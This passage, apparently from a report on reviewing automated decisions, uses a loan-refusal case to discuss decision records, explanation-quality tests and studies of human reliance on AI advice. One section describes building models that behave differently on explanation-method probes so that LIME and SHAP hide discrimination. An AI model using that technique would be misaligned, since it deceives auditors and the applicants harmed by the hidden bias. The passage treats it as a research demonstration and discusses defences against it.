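| Model version: 3.2 | Which model scored the applicant. The current model shows only how the lender would score her today. |
| Inputs and source: income £28,000 from the application, debt £18,000 from the credit bureau | Whether the lender used the wrong debt. The corrected file shows no trace of the error. |
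| Output: 34% risk | Whether a rerun gives the same score as the original run |
| Threshold: refuse at 20% or above | Whether the error changed the decision |
| Explanation shown: debt 15 points, income 9 points | Whether the officer had a reason to look more closely at the debt |
| Officer's action and reason: confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds, "high debt" | Whether he considered the case himself or simply accepted the score |

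With all six records, the handler can reconstruct the decision. She runs version 3.2 on the original data and gets 34%, which suggests that she has the right model and inputs. She then changes only the debt, to £6,000, and the model predicts a risk of 13%. Under the old 20% threshold, the lender would have made an offer, so the wrong debt figure caused the refusal. If the lender had not recorded that threshold, she might have applied today's 12% threshold and wrongly concluded that the mistake made no difference.

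She should rely on the stored explanation rather than calculate a new one, because a SHAP chart based on this year's customers might give debt a different number of points. Only the stored chart shows what the officer saw. It listed debt first, which gave him a reason to check the figure.

A rerun cannot recover the officer's own reasoning. If the lender asks him now why he confirmed the refusal, he may sincerely give a reason that occurred to him only afterwards. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales says courts are markedly reluctant to accept such reasons from public officials, particularly when no record from the time supports them. He thinks courts should be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, because a system often cannot give reasons on the spot, but should still examine them carefully.

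The note "high debt" is weak evidence of independent judgement, and the 40 seconds suggest that the officer did not open her statements. For a public body, such a record could decide the case. Sales suggests that an official may lawfully use an automated system if he can show that he exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. A year would normally be too late to seek judicial review, since the usual limit is three months. Sales wants judges to extend this limit more readily where an opaque system slows the collection of evidence.

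Even the complete log proves only that the credit bureau reported a debt of £18,000. To show that the applicant did not owe it, the handler needs evidence from outside the log, such as her statements or the bureau's correction.

### Datasheets, model cards and replay

The handler could rerun the decision only because the developers had documented and stored the model. Two standard documents cover much of the model-building stage. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer set questions about it, including why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what others may use it for. The lender should disclose in its datasheet, for instance, that the data cover only people to whom it lent money. One person can rarely complete a datasheet alone, because the people who collect the data often work in a different team or organisation from those who build the model.

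A model card does the same job for a trained model. Its nine headings include intended use, the groups of people and conditions that affect performance, the test results and the data behind them, and ethical concerns. From the card, a reviewer could learn that developers never tested version 3.2 on self-employed applicants. Both documents describe a model or dataset in general and contain nothing about what happened to this applicant, so they help most with a review of the whole process.

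Version control links the general documents to an individual case. The software saves each state of the code or model with an identifier, a date and the name of the person who changed it. If every entry in the decision log includes the identifier, a reviewer can retrieve the exact model that produced a score. A person still has to supply the reason for each change. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the short notes that programmers attach to their changes as an example of a record that software cannot produce by itself.

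A missing version history can make a decision hard to review. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision-making* gives the example of a British government tool that flags marriages for investigation. Correspondence showed that the tool had gone from eight criteria to six, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the criteria they knew about are among the six. A couple flagged by an earlier version would struggle to find out what had counted against them.

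To replay a decision, the lender needs the trained model itself, the code that prepares the data and the software both ran on. Cobbe and colleagues note that training records allow "some degree" of reconstruction. Rudin observed that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so a rebuilt model is a risky substitute for the original.

*Brain API* (2026) presents a control system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and includes a small comparison of its full decision record with an ordinary log. Its developers posed six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards, such as whether the system admitted a request and whether anyone could derive the decision again. The full record was enough to answer all six, and the ordinary log only two. However, the developers chose the questions themselves, and deriving the decision again only requires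 finding the highest-ranked option that passed the policy checks, which is far simpler than rerunning a credit model. Agents also need more detailed logs than the lender's model does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that these logs include rejected plans, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that logs which satisfy EU law may still not show which step determined the outcome.

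### Does the reviewer need to know how the model works?

Cobbe and colleagues claim that courts could mostly review automated decisions without an explanation of how the model works. The loan complaint supports this claim. The handler found the wrong debt, proved that it had changed the result and showed that the human check was weak, without looking inside the model.

Records were also central to a dispute over Apple Card credit limits. Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) recounts that New York's financial regulator began investigating the bank behind the card in November 2019, after people complained on Twitter that it gave women lower limits. According to Banking Dive, the investigators went through thousands of pages of records, written answers and interviews, and analysed data on roughly 400,000 New Yorkers. They found no violations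 of fair lending law, and the regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Data on that scale can help show whether a bank treats men and women differently, which an explanation of one customer's credit limit cannot do. However, the bank's written answers and data may have included details of how its model worked, so the case does not prove that the investigators could ignore the model.

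Sales expects courts to need more evidence than the framework suggests. Judges usually decide judicial reviews on written evidence, without cross-examination. Sales predicts that challenges to automated decisions will require detailed evidence of how the systems work and how they affect people, and he thinks claimants may need to see the code. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) suggests that if an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again. These are one judge's views, given in lectures rather than rulings. He also expects courts to rely more on documents from the design of a system, the kind of records the framework would have developers keep.

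The claim is weakest when a complaint concerns what the model did with its inputs. A list of inputs shows only what the model could have used. Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model, for example, used only three of its ten available features. If a lender's list includes postcode but not race, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model used postcode as a stand-in for race. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that such stand-ins are a particular problem for machine learning.

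A reviewer can investigate further by running the stored model with a different postcode, or by comparing refusal rates between groups. She still does not have to read the model, but she needs a working copy of it, and for the comparison she needs data on race that the lender may not hold. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose adding algorithm audits to the duty of candour, which requires public authorities to tell a court all the relevant facts, so that courts have evidence about the systems themselves. The framework's claim therefore holds for complaints about wrong data, unsuitable purposes and officials who let the score determine the decision, but complaints about hidden discrimination require someone to test how the model behaves.

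### Too many records, or too few

Records of a whole decision process can reveal a great deal about the people in it, and police or surveillance agencies may want them. Cobbe and colleagues are especially concerned about the risk to people who are already vulnerable. They recommend recording only what is relevant and proportionate, encrypting the records, restricting access to them, and logging who opens them. These measures can't entirely remove the conflict between privacy and review. A lender that deletes an applicant's data after six months protects her privacy but destroys the evidence she will need if she complains after a year.

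Large quantities of records are expensive to store and can overwhelm the reviewer. Cobbe and colleagues respond that reviewability does not require recording everything. Organisations should decide who is likely to ask questions at each step, keep the records those people will need and convert raw logs into a form they can read.

Incomplete records carry the opposite danger, because they can lead a reviewer to blame the wrong thing. If the lender had kept the 34% score but not the source of the debt figure, the handler might have blamed the model for the credit bureau's mistake. Cobbe and colleagues recommend working through all twelve steps systematically, rather than documenting only the parts that already look suspicious. This is advice to keep enough, whereas they answer the first two objections by advising organisations to keep less. The four tests help an organisation look for a balance,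 but they do not show when it has found one, and a reviewer may ask a question that nobody foresaw.

Staff may also distort the records, which is one reason the accuracy test is hard to meet. Chappidi, Cobbe, Singh and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 58% said that record-keeping had changed the organisation, nearly always for the better. But 23% said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Since the respondents came from an online panel and described their own workplaces, the figures are only a rough guide to how common such behaviour is.

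Software can detect some defects in a record but cannot establish whether the record is true. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, introducing one defect into each version. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits of the decision and the way to challenge it were blank. Brandes points out that a false record can pass every such check. Tamper-proof storage does not solve the problem. Drawing on *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), Brandes notes that a log written only by the organisation under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing.

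Nobody appears to have published a trial of the complete framework in a working organisation, so its benefits for reviewers have been argued for but not measured. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) finds a similar gap in the law and calls for research on how public law operates in practice when people challenge automated decisions. Cobbe and colleagues left the format of records to later work. NIST issued draft templates for AI documentation in July 2026, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a final draft of a logging standard.

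Records in a standard format may still be uninformative. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content, and platforms submit these statements to a public database in a fixed format. Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to classify the text and then checking the results himself. In 18 of the 25, the free text did not explain why the content broke the rule.

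## How can the quality of an explanation be tested?

The complaints handler could learn from the lender's log that the officer had seen a chart with 15 points for debt and 9 for income. She could not learn from it whether the chart described the model accurately, or whether it would have helped anyone catch a mistake. A program can partly check the chart's accuracy, but finding out whether it helps people catch mistakes requires an experiment with people.

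### From real work to automatic checks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged explanations by the standard "you'll know it when you see it". They described three kinds of test, ordered by how close each comes to real use. In an application-grounded test, the intended users do their real work. For example, loan officers decide applications with and without the explanation, and researchers compare their errors. In a human-grounded test, people without special training do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting the model's decision. A functionally grounded test involves no people and uses a program to compute a proxy for quality, such as the length of the explanation.

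Testing explanations in real work gives the strongest evidence, but radiologists' and loan officers' time is expensive. Automatic tests are cheap enough to run on thousands of explanations, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation works. For example, cutting a decision tree from twelve rules to six improves the explanation only if people can do more with the shorter tree.

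An automatic test also needs a specific property to measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) draws twelve such properties from the literature. The table applies each one to the loan officer's chart.

| Property | Question about the chart |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Do the points reflect what the model computed? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does the chart cover? |
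| Consistency | Does the same application always get the same chart? |
| Continuity | Do nearly identical applications get similar charts? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the result was a refusal and not an offer? |
| Covariate complexity | Are the features things an officer understands, such as debt? |
| Compactness | Is it short enough to take in? |
| Composition | Are the format and layout clear? |
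| Confidence | Does it show how certain the score or the explanation is? |
| Context | Does it suit the officer's needs and expertise? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the officer already knows and believes? |
| Controllability | Can the officer correct it or interact with it? |

People easily confuse correctness, also called faithfulness, with coherence. LIME's emphasis on "Posting" in the newsgroup messages was correct but not coherent. When an explanation looks absurd, either the model or the explanation method may be at fault, and people can't tell which by looking at the explanation. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods, and a third of them offered only reasonable-looking examples as evidence. Most of the papers that measured quality covered just one or two of the twelve properties, and coherence was among those measured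 most often.

### Deleting the features that rank highest

If debt really drives the applicant's score, taking it away should change the score a great deal. A deletion test works like this:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Delete the highest-ranked feature, put some filler in its place and rerun the model.
3. Delete the next feature and rerun the model, until none is left.
4. Compare the fall in the output with the fall under another ranking, such as a random one.

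The SHAP calculation has already produced the numbers the lender needs for a small test. Suppose one explanation ranks debt first and a rival ranks income first.

| Predicted risk | Debt ranked first | Income ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete application | 34% | 34% |
| After the first deletion | 16% | 22% |
| After the second deletion | 10% | 10% |

The risk falls faster when debt is deleted first. The two risk figures after deletion average 13%, against 16% for the rival explanation, so the explanation that ranks debt first does better on this test. Deleting debt also brings the risk below the lender's 20% limit, which would turn the refusal into an offer, while deleting income would not. The reverse check keeps only the debt, and the risk is then 22%, which is still a refusal. Debt alone is therefore enough to account for the decision, a property Nauta and colleagues call output-completeness.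 A single applicant is weak evidence, so researchers average such results over many cases.

The test here replaces removed features with the same filler that the interventional version of SHAP uses, so it puts explanations that define a feature's absence differently at a disadvantage.

The filler can also distort the test. Setting a deleted value to zero, or blacking out part of a head scan, gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the deleted part did not matter. Nauta and colleagues describe several responses to this problem. Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features, but they are then testing a different model from the one that made the decision. Others have a generative network fill the gap with plausible content, or take values from real data. But plausible filler may restore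 much of the information that the test was supposed to remove, for example if software infers a typical debt from the rest of the application. The outline of a deleted region can also reveal information, since a blank patch in the shape of a bleed still shows where the bleed was and how large it was.

### Randomising the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the network it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this. They computed a map for a trained image classifier, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. Since this destroys what the network had learned, its map should look different.

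Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers to find influential regions. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, no matter how badly Adebayo and colleagues damaged the network. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model or training data.

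Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image such as a black one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had disappeared. Someone looking at the map could have thought it was still a sound explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on them. It memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. A method that explains how a network has learned to relate images to labels should produce a different map for this network than for one trained on the true labels. They point out that if a map stayed the same when the diagnoses for a set of CT scans were randomised, it could not have explained how the scans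 relate to the diagnoses.

A radiologist has strong reason to distrust a heat map that fails these tests but only weak reason to trust one that passes, because a map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong region.

### Small changes and known answers

A stability test changes the input slightly and checks whether the explanation stays similar. The lender could raise the applicant's debt from £18,000 to £18,100, confirm that the predicted risk is still about 34%, and compare the top features or the order of the bars in the two charts. Confirming the risk is essential because the prediction of a boosted-tree model can jump at a particular value, and a different explanation may then be correct. LIME samples at random, so the lender should first explain the identical application several times to see how much the explanation varies when the input stays the same.

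Stability is easy to achieve by being uninformative. A chart that blamed debt for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

Other tests use a model whose reasoning the tester already knows. The lender could run its explanation software on the old scorecard, treating it as a black box, and compare the result with the card's actual points. For images, one team generated pictures of flowers that differed only in the colour of one part and checked whether the explanation picked out that part. The tester also has to confirm that the network classifies such pictures almost perfectly, because otherwise the network may not have learned the intended rule. These tests come closest to checking an explanation against a known correct answer, but software that explains a scorecard correctly may still fail on boosted trees.

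### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had found disagreements between the results. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers were not comparable across methods. Instead, they compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

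Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these habits. The simplest is the fraction of top features that two explanations share. If three of SHAP's top five features are also in LIME's top five, agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts only features that have the same rank in both lists.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data with twenty features than on COMPAS data with seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as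 choosing a favourite method, or came from people who did not know how to choose.

When two explanation methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things. SHAP and LIME do, so they can rank a feature such as debt differently and both be right. Agreement does not prove correctness either, since two methods may share a flaw. *EXCODER* (2026), on explanations for time-series classifiers, sensibly counts agreement between methods as evidence of coherence and uses other tests, such as deletion, to assess other aspects of quality.

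### Models built to mislead

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP feed to a model don't resemble real cases. Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They used criminal justice and lending data to build classifiers that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the altered inputs, which made the explanations look innocuous. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

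The demonstration assumes a developer who intends to deceive and can design the model around the explanation method. It is not evidence that honest developers' explanations hide bias this way, but it matters to a lender or regulator who has to take a provider's word. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect concealed bias substantially better than either method alone. A simpler safeguard is to compare refusal rates between groups of real applicants, because discrimination against them would show up in those rates.

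### What the impossibility theorems prove

An attribution may not answer the question someone has, even if the developers are honest and the calculations are exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, as SHAP's 9 and 15 points add up to 24. It is linear if, whenever a model merely adds up separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own.

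A model that uses only debt might predict a risk of 34% for the applicant, who owes £18,000, and 10% on average. Completeness alone then fixes the contribution of debt at 24 points. In one such model, the predicted risk is still rising at £18,000, so paying off £1,000 would lower it. In another, the risk peaks at £17,000 and is falling at £18,000, so paying off £1,000 would raise it. Debt receives 24 points in both, so the officer cannot tell from this figure which model he has.

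The main theorem covers any rule for guessing from the attribution how the model behaves near the applicant, for instance whether the risk is rising or falling:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the rule's lowest success rate across all models in which the risk is rising, and sensitivity is its lowest success rate across all models in which the risk is falling. A rule that guarantees 80% success when the risk is falling can guarantee at most 20% when it is rising. Tossing a coin guarantees 50% in both cases, which is an equally good trade-off.

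Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, that some of the comparison data lie outside the small range in question, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough for a model's output to vary freely outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, which is why attributions answer such questions correctly for linear models. The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, so a particular lender's model may be easier to interpret. The theorem also doesn't change the original meaning of the 24 points.

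Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets to see whether real models avoid the worst case. They tested whether explanation methods could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

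Their remedy is to define the question and test the model directly, by changing the feature and rerunning the model. This can take many runs when the question is broad. In their example, finding out whether a model responds to any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 runs. The loan officer's question is much narrower, and a few runs with debts between £16,000 and £20,000 would answer it well enough.

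In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that when features are correlated, no overall ranking of them can order every pair, stay the same after retraining and be faithful to every version of the model. Suppose a lender gives such a ranking in its model documentation, and income is closely correlated with the ratio of debt to income. One trained version of the model relies more on income, while another relies more on the ratio. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them first, so if it stays the same after retraining, it will be wrong about one of the two versions.

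The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so this problem is common. They recommend averaging the attributions over many trained versions and reporting ties where the order is unsettled. But the average describes what such models tend to learn, and an officer who has to explain one refusal needs to know about the version that made it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features together can avoid this failure.

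### Tests with people

Experiments with people can measure three things. The first is whether an explanation helps them predict the model's output. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an applicant's details and state what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to reverse it. The explanation must not give away the answer, as "Her debts made her too risky" gives away a refusal. It is therefore safer to show participants explanations of some cases and have them predict the output in others.

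A second test is whether people can find a planted fault. A researcher might train a model on data in which most of the defaulters happen to have the same branch code, and see whether loan officers notice that the model relies on it. Some participants should receive a sound model, so that the researcher can tell people who detect the fault from people who suspect every model.

The third test is whether explanations help people make better decisions. Officers handle applications for which the researcher knows the right answer, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher counts the errors in each group. A good result on the other tests does not guarantee a good result on this one. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at correcting mistakes.

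The applicant's chart could easily pass one test and fail another. It passes the deletion test, and an officer who has seen a few such charts could probably predict her refusal. But nothing in the chart reveals the other customer's £12,000, so it may fail a test in which the planted fault is a wrong debt. If the lender attached the note "Compare the debt with the applicant's statements" to every refusal, the note would fail any test of faithfulness because it contains no information about the model, yet it might lead the officer to the mistake. A printout of every rule in the boosted trees would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the model's decisions.

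Researchers seldom run any of these experiments. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation with people. Those 128 papers are 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all 18,254.

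The true share is probably higher, because the search misses any study that a paper mentions only in its main text. Nauta and colleagues read the papers in their review themselves and found user studies in 22%. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims of faithfulness testing in 56%. The three reviews cover different kinds of papers, so the figures do not show a trend, but in each review most papers include no test with people.

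Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many used students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some just asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or compared it with an alternative full of obvious mistakes. In Nauta and colleagues' review, fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field.

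### Tests a deployer could run

There is still no agreed set of tests with pass marks. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe evaluation practice in 2026 as ad hoc. In their survey of researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Nauta and colleagues recommend choosing several tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. A deployer's choice of tests also depends on what the provider lets it do with the model.

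| Test | What the lender needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one application several times | The explanation software | The main reasons change |
| Change a value slightly | Permission to submit test applications | The reasons change although the risk does not |
| Replace the top-ranked feature with real customers' values | Test applications and customer data | The risk moves no more than for a feature chosen at random |
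| Retrain the model several times | Training data and code, often held by the provider | Two features swap places |
| Randomise the weights of a neural network | Access to the model's internals | The heat map stays the same |
| Plant errors in test files | Officers' time | Officers miss as many errors with explanations as without |

A lender that buys its model can run the first three tests and the last one, and could require the other two in its contract with the provider. It should keep the settings that Sarpong and Commey want reported with each result, such as the reference values and how the software altered the inputs, because nobody can repeat the test after an update without them.

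For the retraining test, Caraker and colleagues require at least five versions of the model. Suppose income's average contribution minus the debt ratio's is 4, −3, 5, −2 and 1 points in the five versions. The mean difference is 1 point and its standard error is about 1.6, so their ratio is about 0.6. Caraker and colleagues treat any ratio below 1.96 as unstable, so the lender should report the two features as tied.

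If the explanations fail, the lender can stop relying on them or change the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that international guidance for insurance supervisors accepts tools such as Shapley values and LIME if firms recognise the tools' limitations. The guidance suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the limitations are serious or the risks are high.

Planted errors are the only test in the table that measures what the lender most needs to know, but the test requires many files. If officers catch 12 of 40 wrong debts without the chart and 18 of 40 with it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With 200 files in each group and the same catch rates, that falls to about one time in 500.

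## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

A test with planted errors shows how many of the AI system's mistakes loan officers catch. To find out whether their checking does more good than harm, the lender also has to count the correct decisions they overturn.

### Fifty errors in a thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 of them wrong. One overseer catches 60% of the errors but also overrides 10% of the correct outputs. She corrects 30 errors, misses 20 and introduces 95 new ones, which leaves 115 errors, up from 50. A second overseer catches 80% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct outputs. He misses 10 errors and introduces 19, which leaves 29.

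In general, suppose that *E* of a system's *N* outputs are wrong. If an overseer catches a share *c* of the errors and overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs, then

$$\text{errors left}=E(1-c)+(N-E)f$$

When errors are rare, *f* matters a great deal because an overseer can wrongly override many correct outputs. The first overseer would reduce the number of errors only if she overrode fewer than 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3%.

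Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. The first overseer accepts 40% of the wrong outputs and the second accepts 20%. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They distinguish appropriate reliance from trust and from agreement with the system, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will usually be right without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones.

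An explanation therefore has to help the overseer tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Suppose that explanations only make the first overseer readier to accept any output, so that she now catches 40% of the errors and overrides 4% of the correct outputs. She misses 30 errors and introduces 38, for a total of 68 wrong results, down from 115. Her overall accuracy improves, but she catches fewer errors, and she would still be more accurate if she accepted every output. If each missed error does ten times as much damage as each correct output she overrides, the total damage rises from 295 units to 338.

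If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, explanations can look successful even when they don't improve oversight. To learn whether they do, researchers have to report separately how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they accept correct ones.

### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant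 difference to either result.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task made a much bigger difference. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% at classifying birds. It rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

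This is awkward for human oversight, because organisations often adopt a system because it is more accurate than their staff. When the law or ethics still requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and people assisted by an AI system did better than that.

The finding on explanations is less direct, because it rests largely on comparisons between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether explanations work only with some types of AI.

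Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made a more direct comparison by combining 33 studies of classification tasks in which a separate group worked under each condition. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the advice without explanations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one percentage point.

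Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, how researchers allocated participants to groups and whether they excluded people afterwards. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07, and the interval just included zero. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar cases) made no significant difference.

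Haag measured the share of decisions that people got right, so an average gain of 0.09 could mean that people caught slightly more errors, or that they accepted more correct advice and caught no more errors than before. Individual experiments that separate these two effects suggest that the second is more common.

### More acceptance, whether or not the advice is right

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law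 school admission test.

Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, which LIME identified for some groups and a researcher chose for others. No program could produce sensible explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote short arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers. Participants who judged reviews earned the largest bonuses only if they were more accurate than the AI, which gave them a reason not to agree with it blindly.

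On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, people caught somewhat more errors with the explanation than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

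Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a much newer model, GPT-5.1. They studied multi-modal advice, which combines different kinds of data. The 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings, and three car experts had determined the right answers beforehand. The AI gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

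| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The fuller displays look better in the right-hand column, but the other two columns show that people who saw them accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, much like the invented overseer whose errors fell from 115 to 68. Mishra and colleagues selected the listings so that the AI was right about 75% of them, so every group would have done better by accepting all the advice. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

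Explanations significantly increased the acceptance of correct advice. The overriding of wrong advice fell slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7% across the groups, but this could easily be due to chance. Showing the separate verdicts reduced the overriding of wrong advice more, from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop. People were swayed when the two verdicts agreed but hardly reacted when they conflicted. The study made the AI equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Showing conflicting verdicts might help more in a system where conflict does indicate an error, provided that overseers know this.

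*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined why an explanation would make wrong advice more convincing. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, and about half saw SHAP explanations with the AI's advice. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct judgement of their own for wrong advice. People who found the system more transparent did this less. But they also thought the system more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with giving up more correct judgements. The researchers varied only the explanations and measured the attitudes with a questionnaire, so the experiment does not prove that the attitudes caused the behaviour.

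### Clinicians and a biased model

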